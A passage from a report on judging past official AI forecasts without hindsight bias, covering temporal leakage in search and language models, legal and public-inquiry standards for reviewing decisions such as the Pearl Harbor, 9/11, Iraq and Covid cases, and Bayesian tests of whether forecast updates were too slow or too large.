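Search-engine date filters, which most people would use to build the file, let through a lot of later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this with 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, they searched Google for pages from before the day it opened, then used a language model to check the pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue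 from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate, because the language model gave the same grade as human raters on only 76% of a sample of pages, though most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

They found four ways for later information to get in:

- A website had kept updating a page. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
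- An old article had new links beside it. A 2016 article appeared next to a headline about a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page carried the wrong date. One that claimed its last update was in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- An omission was informative. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered the question of whether there had been one by 2024.

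Later information appeared in 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change. The problem would presumably be even worse in a file for 2016.

Even when every search result predates the cutoff, the order of the results can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Search engines rank old pages with current software, which probably favours whatever became important later. A search for early papers on AI could likewise rank the ones that turned out to matter near the top, making them look more prominent than they were at the time.

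El Lahib and colleagues recommend time-stamped, frozen copies of web pages. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds many, but according to *TimeWarp* (2026) it covers only the pages and moments that somebody recorded. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an offline archive with live search that they screen for later information. Paleka and colleagues warn that screening out an updated article can remove evidence that would have misled a forecaster at the time, because the article may have pointed the wrong way before the update. Finding the earlier version is better than discarding the page. Printed newspapers, conference proceedings and library copies of reports avoid the problem because nobody can update them.

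### Why the file needs everyone's forecasts

After a surprising event, journalists look for the person who predicted it. Someone who collects evidence this way will overrate people who always warn. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrate the problem with a simulation of 10,000 events. Each event is a number, usually between −2 and 2, and part of it is knowable beforehand. One forecaster always reports the knowable part, which is the best possible forecast. Another always predicts the long-run average, zero. A third, whom they call the extremist, always adds 2.5 to the best possible forecast.

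| Forecaster | Average error over all events | Average error over the highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all the events, the extremist's error is about four times that of the best forecaster, but among the highest 5% of events the extremist has the smaller error. Those events were so high largely because of the part nobody could have known, so an honest forecast was too low for nearly all of them, and the extremist's pointless addition happened to make up the difference.

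Someone who has predicted every year since 2000 that AGI will arrive the next year will look prescient if it eventually does. Likewise, someone who dismisses every advance will look right after a disappointing year. This problem can also affect the forecasts themselves. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate its probability, because nobody will check their false alarms.

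Lerch and colleagues advise grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. If an AI researcher has said "within five years" about translation, driverless cars and a dozen other things, the file should include all these statements, so the judge can count how many had come true by the date of the file. That record shows how seriously officials should have taken the researcher's next warning. It may also vindicate someone who seems extreme because of one famous quotation but was usually right about smaller matters.

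### Judges who don't know the ending

Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcome would then read the file and give a probability, much as the planning group did in the flood experiment. Few people who can assess AI research would be unaware of the outcome, so the organiser has to hide it or work around readers' knowledge of it.

One option is to disguise the case by changing the names and dates and replacing AI with an invented technology. Expert judges may still recognise the case. In *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), language models worked out company names and dates that had been hidden from them. Patients in medical trials can similarly guess which treatment they received, and some trials ask for the guess at the end. The organiser could also ask judges of an evidence file to guess the case, then compare the judgements of those who guessed correctly with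 those of the rest.

Another option is to ask experts about smaller developments whose outcomes few people remember. An expert who knows about ChatGPT may not know how far the error rate on a particular translation test fell between 2016 and 2018. If so, her estimate from the file would show how she reads a trend without knowing the outcome.

The request itself can also reveal something about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Someone who is asked to answer as if it were 2021, but knows the test is taking place in 2025, can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Likewise, people who receive a file on an old government forecast will suspect that something dramatic followed. Mixing in files on technologies that developed slowly or went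 nowhere would make that guess less reliable. How well these precautions would work on AI policy is an open question.

### Asking a language model to forget

Language models learn from text up to a certain date, the training cutoff. A capable model with a 2015 cutoff could judge a forecast from that year without knowing what happened afterward, but today's capable models have cutoffs in 2024 or later. Several researchers have therefore told current models to answer as if it were an earlier year.

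*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports that prompting a model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date worked about 82.5% of the time for plain facts, such as who was president in a given year, but only about 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer without being mentioned in the question. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hasn't happened yet. Compiling an evidence file mostly involves this second kind of question, since a model can avoid mentioning ChatGPT while still giving extra weight to the papers that led to it.

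Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can forecast as if they didn't know what happened after a given date. They gave nine models 477 questions and compared those whose answers the models had probably seen in training with those settled later. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Models did much better on the questions they had probably seen, and telling them to ignore everything after the start of 2023 removed only 48% of that advantage.

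Models that write out long reasoning before answering barely mentioned later events in their explanations, yet they kept a larger advantage than the other models. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that it has ignored later events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models had been much better at the Olympics type of question. Both results can be right, because the earlier test measured whether a model would switch to the answer that fitted the earlier date, while Li and colleagues tested whether its probabilities were still suspiciously accurate.

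Economists have found the same weakness in language models. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) report in *ChatMacro* that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard methods when it was prompted to forecast as if from a past date, but were largely inaccurate when it forecast the real future. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that models mix the first published version of an economic figure with later revisions, the error Orphanides set out to remove. A model can help sort the documents in a file, but no number in the file should come from the model's memory.

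### Models with an end date

Some researchers have instead trained models only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of 12 models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, which covers most of the period when governments have made forecasts about AI. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes others, including a yearly series from 1999 to 2024.

Each DatedGPT model has only 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, so it is unlikely to weigh a stack of research papers well. *Chronologic* (2026) shows the trade-off with Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Talkie's original version was the best of the tested models at judging which wording was authentic for its period, but its conversational version scored 23 on knowledge questions, against 94 for the modern model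 Kimi K3.

A model with no knowledge of later events can also make confident mistakes. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers cast doubt on whether there would be a second world war. This doesn't prove that a careful person in 1930 should have doubted it, since a weak model can misread good evidence.

These models sometimes have knowledge from after their cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) notes that Talkie correctly names the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues trained their own model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1914, and had to strip out library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. Teaching such a model to answer questions can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or modern models.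 Luo and colleagues built the example answers only from words in the old documents, apart from a short list of words such as "the". They then tested several historical models on events from 1700 to 2025, and the models predicted descriptions of events after their cutoffs less well, as they should.

### Checking a model for leaks

The usual check is to compare a model's forecasts on questions settled before its training cutoff with its forecasts on questions settled afterwards. If the earlier ones are much better, the model has supposedly seen the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff. Four failed, although they couldn't have seen any answers. Models know more about the months near their cutoff, so they forecast the following weeks better than the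 following year. A model can also pass the check, with similar scores on both sets of questions, and still have seen answers.

A small leak of later information can distort a forecast a lot. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give an event a 10% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the model halfway to certainty, to 55%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.20. According to Zhang and Stadie, leaks matter most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered heavily. A sudden advance in AI fits both conditions, so it would be among the worst subjects for this kind of test.

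They suggest two better checks. One looks for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, since accuracy based on real knowledge should decline gradually, while accuracy based on memorised answers should drop at once. The other compares the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Using these checks, they found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also found only a modest effect when using dated models to predict next-day share prices from news. Leakage therefore depends on the model and the task, so a tester has to measure it each time.

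Forecasters can save the evidence for an open forecast before anyone knows the outcome. *ForecastGym* (2026), a test for forecasting software, stores what each search service returns at the time and adds the outcome only after the question is settled. A government that makes a forecast about AGI in 2030 could do the same now by saving its briefings, the current surveys and the strongest objections, all with today's date. Critics in 2030 would then have a record collected without knowledge of the outcome.

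## By what standard do courts and public inquiries judge past decisions?

An evidence file shows what officials could have known, but someone still has to judge what a competent official would have concluded from it. Courts and public inquiries face the same problem when they review a decision that went wrong. Lawyers usually call the competent person "reasonable", a term whose meaning varies between areas of law.

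### Negligence and the knowledge of the day

In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, judges compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position at the same time. The English case Roe v Minister of Health shows how much weight they can give to the date. In 1947 two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations in hospital. The hospital had stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that some phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see.

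A textbook described this danger in 1951, so doctors knew of it by the time the appeal court ruled in 1954. The judges still found no negligence, because a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have known. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," Lord Justice Denning wrote. He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning could expect to be found negligent.

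English judges have given professionals some latitude when experts disagree. Under the Bolam test, which dates from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, even if others would have objected. In 1997 the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

Common practice is not always a defence, though. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug owners supplied them. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because they could have obtained the warnings cheaply and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

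### Company directors and informed decisions

American judges give company directors more protection. Under the business judgement rule, as Delaware courts apply it, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision served the company. Unless shareholders rebut that presumption, judges don't ask whether the decision was wise.

Citigroup's shareholders tried to sue its directors over losses on risky American mortgages. They listed public warnings that the directors had supposedly ignored, including a 2005 newspaper column in which the economist Paul Krugman described a housing bubble. A Delaware judge dismissed that part of the case in 2009. He thought the warnings were signs of a worsening market, not evidence that the directors had knowingly neglected their duties. He also warned that it is hard for a court to decide in hindsight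 whether directors weighed a risk properly. Critics who accuse governments of missing AI often produce a similar list of public warnings.

Directors lose the protection if they decide without informing themselves. In 1980 the board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. The directors had heard a 20-minute oral presentation and seen neither a valuation nor the written terms. The price was well above the shares' market price, but in Smith v Van Gorkom (1985) Delaware's supreme court found the directors grossly negligent because of how they had made the decision.

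This rule fits governments less well than the negligence standard does. Shareholders who dislike a board can sell their shares, but citizens can't easily leave a country whose ministry has misjudged a technology. A ministry would also meet the rule if it read every relevant paper and then chose a probability that none of them supported.

### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight is an acute problem for patent examiners because they see the finished invention before judging whether it was obvious. In the United States, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious, before the application, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. In Graham v John Deere (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differed from it and how skilled ordinary practitioners were. Judges may also consider whether people had long wanted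 a solution and whether others had tried and failed to find one. This evidence helps counter hindsight because it concerns what people did before anyone knew the answer.

For years, the US appeal court for patents also looked for a teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a practitioner to combine earlier ideas. In KSR v Teleflex (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a rigid version of that requirement because ordinary practitioners can combine ideas without written prompting, but it still warned against hindsight. European examiners ask whether a practitioner would have arrived at the invention, which is harder to prove than that the practitioner could have done so.

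Someone who claims that an AI breakthrough was obvious could face the same questions. Investors and rival laboratories stood to profit from anticipating it, so if hardly any of them prepared for it, the average government adviser probably couldn't have seen it coming either. If investors and laboratories had been spending heavily on the approach behind it for two years, advisers had much less excuse for missing it.

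### Pearl Harbor and September 11

Public inquiries examine the substance of decisions more freely than judges reviewing a company board. Many borrow from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had relevant materials but failed to anticipate the Japanese attack "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones". In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor, and American codebreakers had translated the message by October. It looks decisive now, but Japanese officials were also collecting reports on many other ports.

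The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter at the start of its verdict, in the chapter of its 2004 report titled *Foresight-and Hindsight*. The commissioners say they asked whether insights that seem apparent now "would really have been meaningful at the time". They then tried to recover the mood of the period. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and as far as the commissioners could tell, no pollster in 2000 or early 2001 had thought terrorism important enough to ask about in a major national survey.

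This approach led the commissioners to praise one official forecast and fault its successor. In July 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted attacks inside the United States and named the White House, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. They expected the threat to come from loose, temporary groups. The commissioners called this an excellent summary of what was then known. In 1996 and 1997, the agencies learned that Osama bin Laden led an organisation with its own commanders and targets. Their 1997 update left this out, gave him three sentences in six pages and never mentioned al-Qaeda. They produced no other national estimate of terrorism before the September 2001 attacks.

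The commissioners' case is weaker on the use of aircraft as weapons. In 1999, aviation security analysts judged a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, said that a warning about it would have been one theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threats. The commissioners reply that intelligence agencies had a method for avoiding surprise attacks, which was to imagine how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs, look for them and prepare defences, but that nobody had applied it to hijacked aircraft. They believe anyone who had would soon have realised that the terrorists needed a suicidal pilot who could fly large jets, and reports from flight schools would then have stood out.

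That criticism concerns a method analysts should have used whether or not an attack followed. Even so, the commissioners chose their example with hindsight. In 1999 a group of 30 to 40 analysts, already busy with other work, would have had to apply the method to trucks, boats and much else.

Comparing the government's response with its own earlier behaviour gives stronger evidence. In December 1999, when the public was nervous about millennium computer failures, police in Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members and a customs agent caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The FBI and intelligence agencies then shared warnings widely, even with local police and airport managers. In the summer of 2001 the CIA's director also tried to raise the alarm, but agencies didn't mobilise in the same way. The 9/11 commissioners could therefore judge the government against what it had done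 18 months earlier, rather than against an imagined ideal.

### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons

British officials faced the opposite charge after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when investigators failed to find the stocks of chemical and biological weapons that ministers had described. The government appointed a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Its terms of reference required it to compare the intelligence both with how the government had evaluated and used it and with what investigators later found in Iraq. Because these comparisons were separate, the committee could judge how far officials had gone beyond their evidence without relying on the later failure to find weapons.

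The Butler Review, published in July 2004, found that judgements in the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons went to the "outer limits" of the available intelligence, though it found no deliberate distortion. The dossier also left out the caveats in the secret assessments behind it, so readers could think the evidence was firmer than it was. Anyone who compared the dossier with those assessments in 2002 could have made that criticism. In this report's terms, the dossier was excessive by the standard of the government's own intelligence.

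### The British response to Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the findings, Hallett accepts that ministers worked under extreme pressure and at first without good data, so anyone assessing what was reasonable must "put the decisions into proper context". She still describes the response as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as "a lost month".

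Like Denning, Hallett expects more of people as knowledge improves. In early 2020, ministers in the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic. They acted late again that autumn, which she calls inexcusable because scientists had predicted a second wave and data and testing had improved.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* rejects the accusation that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong. By then, all four governments had clear advice that anything less would lead to an unacceptable number of deaths. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, blames them for letting the situation reach that point. A government can therefore be late with moderate measures and still be right to impose a drastic one that earlier action might have made unnecessary.

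The inquiry also criticises the risks governments took in late 2021, although the Omicron variant turned out less severe than earlier ones. It says the results "would have been disastrous" if Omicron had been as severe or the vaccines less effective. This avoids outcome bias because the criticism doesn't depend on a disaster having happened. However, the summary gives no indication of how likely that disaster was, and almost any risk looks reckless if only its worst possible result is described.

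Hallett's best-known figure is an example of how hindsight can enter through the calculations. The executive summary states that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this overstated the certainty. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave the evidence, that the model shifted to a week earlier not only the lockdown but also the voluntary restrictions that had begun on 16 March. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which he said rested on all the evidence.

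Ferguson's clarification means that the government would have had to announce the voluntary measures on 9 March to save the estimated 23,000 lives. The inquiry says it became clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than officials had thought. The case for acting on 9 March must therefore rest on the warnings from February, which Hallett thinks were enough, and not on the revised case numbers. The estimated number of deaths also can't show what ministers should have expected, because nobody could calculate it until after the first wave.

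### A vaccination campaign without an epidemic

In early 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus normally found in pigs. Tests suggested that more than 200 other soldiers had caught it. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people. In March, President Ford announced a $135 million programme to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began in October. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in mid-December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. By then, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

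Joseph Califano, who became US health secretary in 1977, asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a public health researcher, to find out what had gone wrong with the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they blamed experts for being overconfident in theories based on little evidence, and officials for committing themselves to more than they had to decide at the time. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so officials had good reason to order it in the spring, but they didn't have to decide whether to inject it until the autumn.

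Neustadt and Fineberg also traced how doubt disappeared as the warning moved up the government. The director of the Center for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. David Mathews, the health secretary, then told the White House budget office that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the vaccine advisory committee, asked what new evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it. His colleagues didn't pursue the question. If they had agreed on an answer, such as no outbreaks anywhere by September, officials could have changed course without having to admit a mistake.

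These criticisms would be valid even if swine flu had spread that winter, although far fewer people would have made them. In this report's terms, making the vaccine was probably justified, but promising in March to inject everyone was excessive.

### Blame and the opposite error

Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect scattered clues before the attacks of September 2001, then, within a few years, for connecting clues too readily before the invasion of Iraq. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who study forecasting, call this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). Such blame encourages analysts to raise more alarms after a missed threat and fewer after a false alarm, but it doesn't help them tell real threats from imaginary ones.

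A hypothetical agency receives 1,000 leads a year, of which 10 are real. Its analysts flag 30 and catch 5 of the real ones. After an attack, they accept weaker evidence, flag 200 leads and catch 8 real ones. They now miss 2 threats instead of 5, but raise 192 false alarms instead of 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a false alarm. The analysts are no better at judging leads, and the next scandal will probably be about a false alarm.

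British analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Butler's committee concluded that "over-reaction to previous errors" had influenced some later assessments. Governments that criticise their advisers for missing one AI advance could likewise lead them to exaggerate the next.

Tetlock and Mellers also doubt that better procedures are enough, because agencies can comply with fashionable guidelines symbolically without forecasting any better. For example, an agency can add a paragraph on alternative views to every paper. The two recommend scoring forecasts and testing which procedures improve them. A government issues too few AGI forecasts to do this, so people judging those forecasts will have to rely more on how officials reached them.

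### Five questions about an official forecast

A judge can use documents from the time to answer five questions about how carefully officials worked. The answers don't establish whether the forecast fell within the range that the evidence supported, because officials can work carefully and still misread the evidence, or guess well without much care.

An inquiry can ask whether officials looked for the relevant evidence. Before the September 11 attacks, staff at the National Security Agency could have identified one future hijacker from their own database, but they waited for another agency to ask. This test is fair only if officials had a reason at the time to look there. It also does not cover cases where officials had the evidence but misread it, as the Americans did with many Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor.

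Inquiries ask whether decision-makers heard people who disagreed. Butler's committee found that British officials had kept an important report on Iraqi chemical weapons from the defence specialists best qualified to assess it. During the pandemic, British ministers relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose role was to give "a cross-disciplinary consensus view" (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). A consensus view can hide how much the group's members disagreed, and GB News reports that Hallett warned of "groupthink" in the group (*'Draconian' lockdowns could have been avoided entirely, damning Covid inquiry report finds*).

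Officials can hear dissenters without taking them seriously. A week before the 2001 attacks, Clarke sent a memo to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, asking whether al-Qaeda was "a big deal". According to the 9/11 Commission, nobody brought the dispute into the open by requesting a national estimate. A judge should also check how officials answered all the main objections, including those that now look foolish, not just the one that proved right.

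One test is whether a document states its uncertainty. Mathews's memo and the Iraq dossier both fail it, and the Covid inquiry's executive summary fails it in one sentence. But on its own, this test rewards vagueness. A minister who says that AI "may or may not" transform the economy has admitted uncertainty without telling anyone what to prepare for.

Alexander asked whether decision-makers had decided in advance what would make them reconsider, and whether they then did so. His question suits AI forecasts because the evidence changes quickly. But a trigger for reconsidering is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. In early 2020 Britain had so little testing capacity that the coronavirus spread undetected, so a rule based on confirmed cases would have prompted action too late. An AI trigger based on a test that models can't yet attempt might also prompt action too late.

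One test is whether informed peers would have differed. If ten careful people read the evidence file and give probabilities from 5% to 25%, an official who said 20% has a good defence, much like a doctor whose practice responsible peers accept under the Bolam test. The spread of their estimates is also a practical guide to the range that the file supported. But peers can share a blind spot, as the tug owners did. All four British governments acted late in early 2020, and their agreement is a poor defence because three of them were relying on the fourth to lead. Many of the people best informed about AI work for a few companies or depend on them for information, so ten similar estimates may amount to only two or three independent opinions.

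## How large should an update be, and when is it too slow or too big?

Because informed peers can all be wrong together, a judge also needs a separate check on how much a piece of news was worth. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, provides one. It gives the size of a justified update from the prior and the likelihood ratio, and it is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

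### From 5% to between 10% and 21%

Suppose the invented digital ministry, some years before the events described earlier, gives a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that AI will do most of the work of junior programmers by the end of 2030. A new AI system then passes a professional programming exam. The ministry's analysts had thought a pass 60% likely if AI was on course to take over the work and 20% likely if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, or about 14%.

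Other careful analysts might choose a ratio as low as 2 or as high as 5.

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 5 to 19 | 20.8% |
| 28.5 | 28.5 to 19 | 60% |

A ministry that stays at 5% after a pass is giving the result no weight, which is too slow if the likelihood ratio is at least 2. Moving to 60% requires a ratio of 28.5, which would hold if, for example, a pass was 57% likely with AI on course and 2% likely otherwise. Analysts who thought a pass 20% likely even if AI wasn't on course can't justify that jump, because their ratio could be at most 100 to 20, or 5.

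The range also depends on the prior. With priors from 3% to 10% and ratios from 2 to 5, it runs from about 6% to 36%. The ministry that stayed at 5% is only just outside it, so the case against it is weak. The ministry at 60% is still far too high.

Analysts often count the same news twice. If the system passes a second exam and they multiply the odds by 3 again, they reach 32%. But a system that has passed one exam will probably pass a similar one, whatever happens to programming later. If the second pass was 90% likely with AI on course and 80% likely otherwise, it multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the correct estimate is about 15%. Five newspaper stories about one product launch add even less evidence.

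The same arithmetic shows how much to discount company forecasts. An AI executive might have a 90% chance of predicting that programmers will soon be redundant if that is true, and a 60% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the prediction raises the ministry's estimate from 5% to about 7%.

### Why sound revisions are unpredictable

Before the first exam, the analysts could have worked out how each result would change their estimate. By their own figures, the system had a 22% chance of passing. A pass would raise their estimate to 13.6%, and a failure would lower it to 2.6%. Weighted by the chance of each result, these two estimates average 5%, which is the estimate they already held.

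Sound forecasters don't expect their estimates to rise or fall on average. If the analysts expected their estimate to be higher next year on average, they would already have a reason to raise it. They can still predict the direction of the next revision. Here a fall was 78% likely, but it would be small, and the less likely rise would be large enough to balance it.

An outsider can therefore test a series of forecasts without knowing the outcome, which helps avoid hindsight bias. Suppose the exam and other news justified 20% at once, but the analysts moved to 10%, then 15%, then 20%, with no further news. Anyone who noticed the habit could predict the next rise, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest slowness. An estimate that jumps from 5% to 35% and then drifts back to 15% suggests overreaction, particularly if this happens after every product launch.

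### Economists who revise in small steps

Economic forecasters leave records long enough to test whether their updates are the right size. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) defines an efficient forecast as one that uses all the information available when it was made. Outsiders rarely know what that information was, so Nordhaus tested a weaker condition, that revisions and errors should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, each revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before.

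*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* examined about 1,200 forecast revisions from 1978 to 1982, covering four major forecasters and their consensus. It also found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, and suggested that they want to avoid looking inconsistent. Ministers have at least as much reason to avoid looking inconsistent.

In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) measure slowness by comparing forecasters' errors with their latest revisions. The error is the outcome minus the revised forecast. If forecasters raise their growth forecast from 2% to 2.5% and growth then averages 3%, the error of 0.5 is as large as the revision. If many forecasts follow this pattern, a line fitted to errors against revisions has a slope of 1, which means that forecasters typically move half as far as they should. Sound forecasting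 would produce a slope of zero. A negative slope means that forecasters overshoot, as when they go from 2% to 3% and growth averages 2.5%. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of slowness among professional forecasters and others, in American and international data.

The average or median forecast in a survey can lag behind the evidence even when every respondent reasons carefully. If three advisers each start at 5% and each has one independent clue that doubles the odds, all three correctly move to 9.5%, so their average is also 9.5%. Someone who had all three clues would be at about 30%. If the advisers had instead all got their clue from the same briefing, 9.5% would be right. The size of the lag therefore depends on how much of their information the respondents share.

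These patterns may also change over time. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, the economist Roman Frydman and a co-author ran this comparison on American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021 and found that the relationship did not stay constant. A critic therefore shouldn't assume that officials lag by a fixed amount and correct for it.

The comparison with errors also requires outcomes, and forecasts of AGI don't have one yet.

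### Comparing movement with certainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that uses only the beliefs themselves. It rests on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, become more certain as a result. They define two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in belief

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

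Uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the forecast is 50%, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In their example, someone waits for two tosses of a fair coin and wants two heads. The initial belief is 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

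The difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty is the excess. For a single step, the algebra reduces to a short formula:

excess = (new belief − old belief) × (1 − 2 × old belief)

The excess is positive when a belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Over many forecasts, a sound forecaster's excess should average zero. If the ministry's estimate goes from 5% to 10%, 20% and 35% in successive years, the excess is positive each year.

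| Revision | Change | 1 − 2 × old belief | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 20% to 35% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Total | | | 0.215 |

The full definitions give the same answer. The movement is 0.035 and uncertainty rose by 0.18, for a total of 0.215.

This total could be a sign of overreaction, since people who exaggerate the meaning of news tend to have a positive excess. But in the economists' records, three rises in a row looked like slowness. Both readings assume that the ministry's starting estimate was right. If 5% was too low, analysts who handled every piece of news correctly would keep being surprised in the same direction and moving towards 50%, producing the same run of rises and the same positive excess.

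Each of the three revisions roughly doubled the ministry's odds. If each year's news justified a ratio of about 2, the updating was right, and a careful analyst who had started at 20% would now be at about 72%, not 35%. If each year's news justified a ratio of only 1.3, and 5% was the right start, the ministry should have reached about 10% and has overreacted. The four forecasts are the same in both cases, so the judge has to go back to the evidence file to find out how large an update each year's news justified.

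The test works better on many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that errors in reporting beliefs would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. Volunteers whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of the year also tended to move too much in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of estimates. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved only about 5% too much.

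### Clear signals and noisy ones

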